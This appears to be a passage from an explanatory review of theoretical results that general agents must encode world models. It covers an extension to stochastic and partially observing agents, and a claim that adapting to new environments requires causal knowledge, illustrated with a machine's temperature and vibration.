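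*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) weakens the assumptions in another way. For deterministic agents, goals with just two alternatives are enough. For example, an optimal agent could be asked to get either a breakdown in a single hard run or s hard runs in a row without one. At p = 0.1, it prefers the streak up to s = 21 and the breakdown after that. At p = 0.4, it prefers the breakdown from s = 2.

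Cifuentes also covers agents that act at random, if δ is below one half, and agents that can't fully observe the state. Even an agent that sees nothing would have to encode the dynamics, because the goals refer to the real states and the agent can achieve one without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without encoding the hidden dynamics. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result, because the proof lets the agent wander at random until it reaches the right state.

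Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose the machine's state includes its temperature and its vibration, and one causes the other within the same step. An agent can plan for any goal using only the probabilities of the next state, without knowing which is the cause. But if someone installs a cooler, the agent needs to know whether lowering the temperature will also reduce the vibration.
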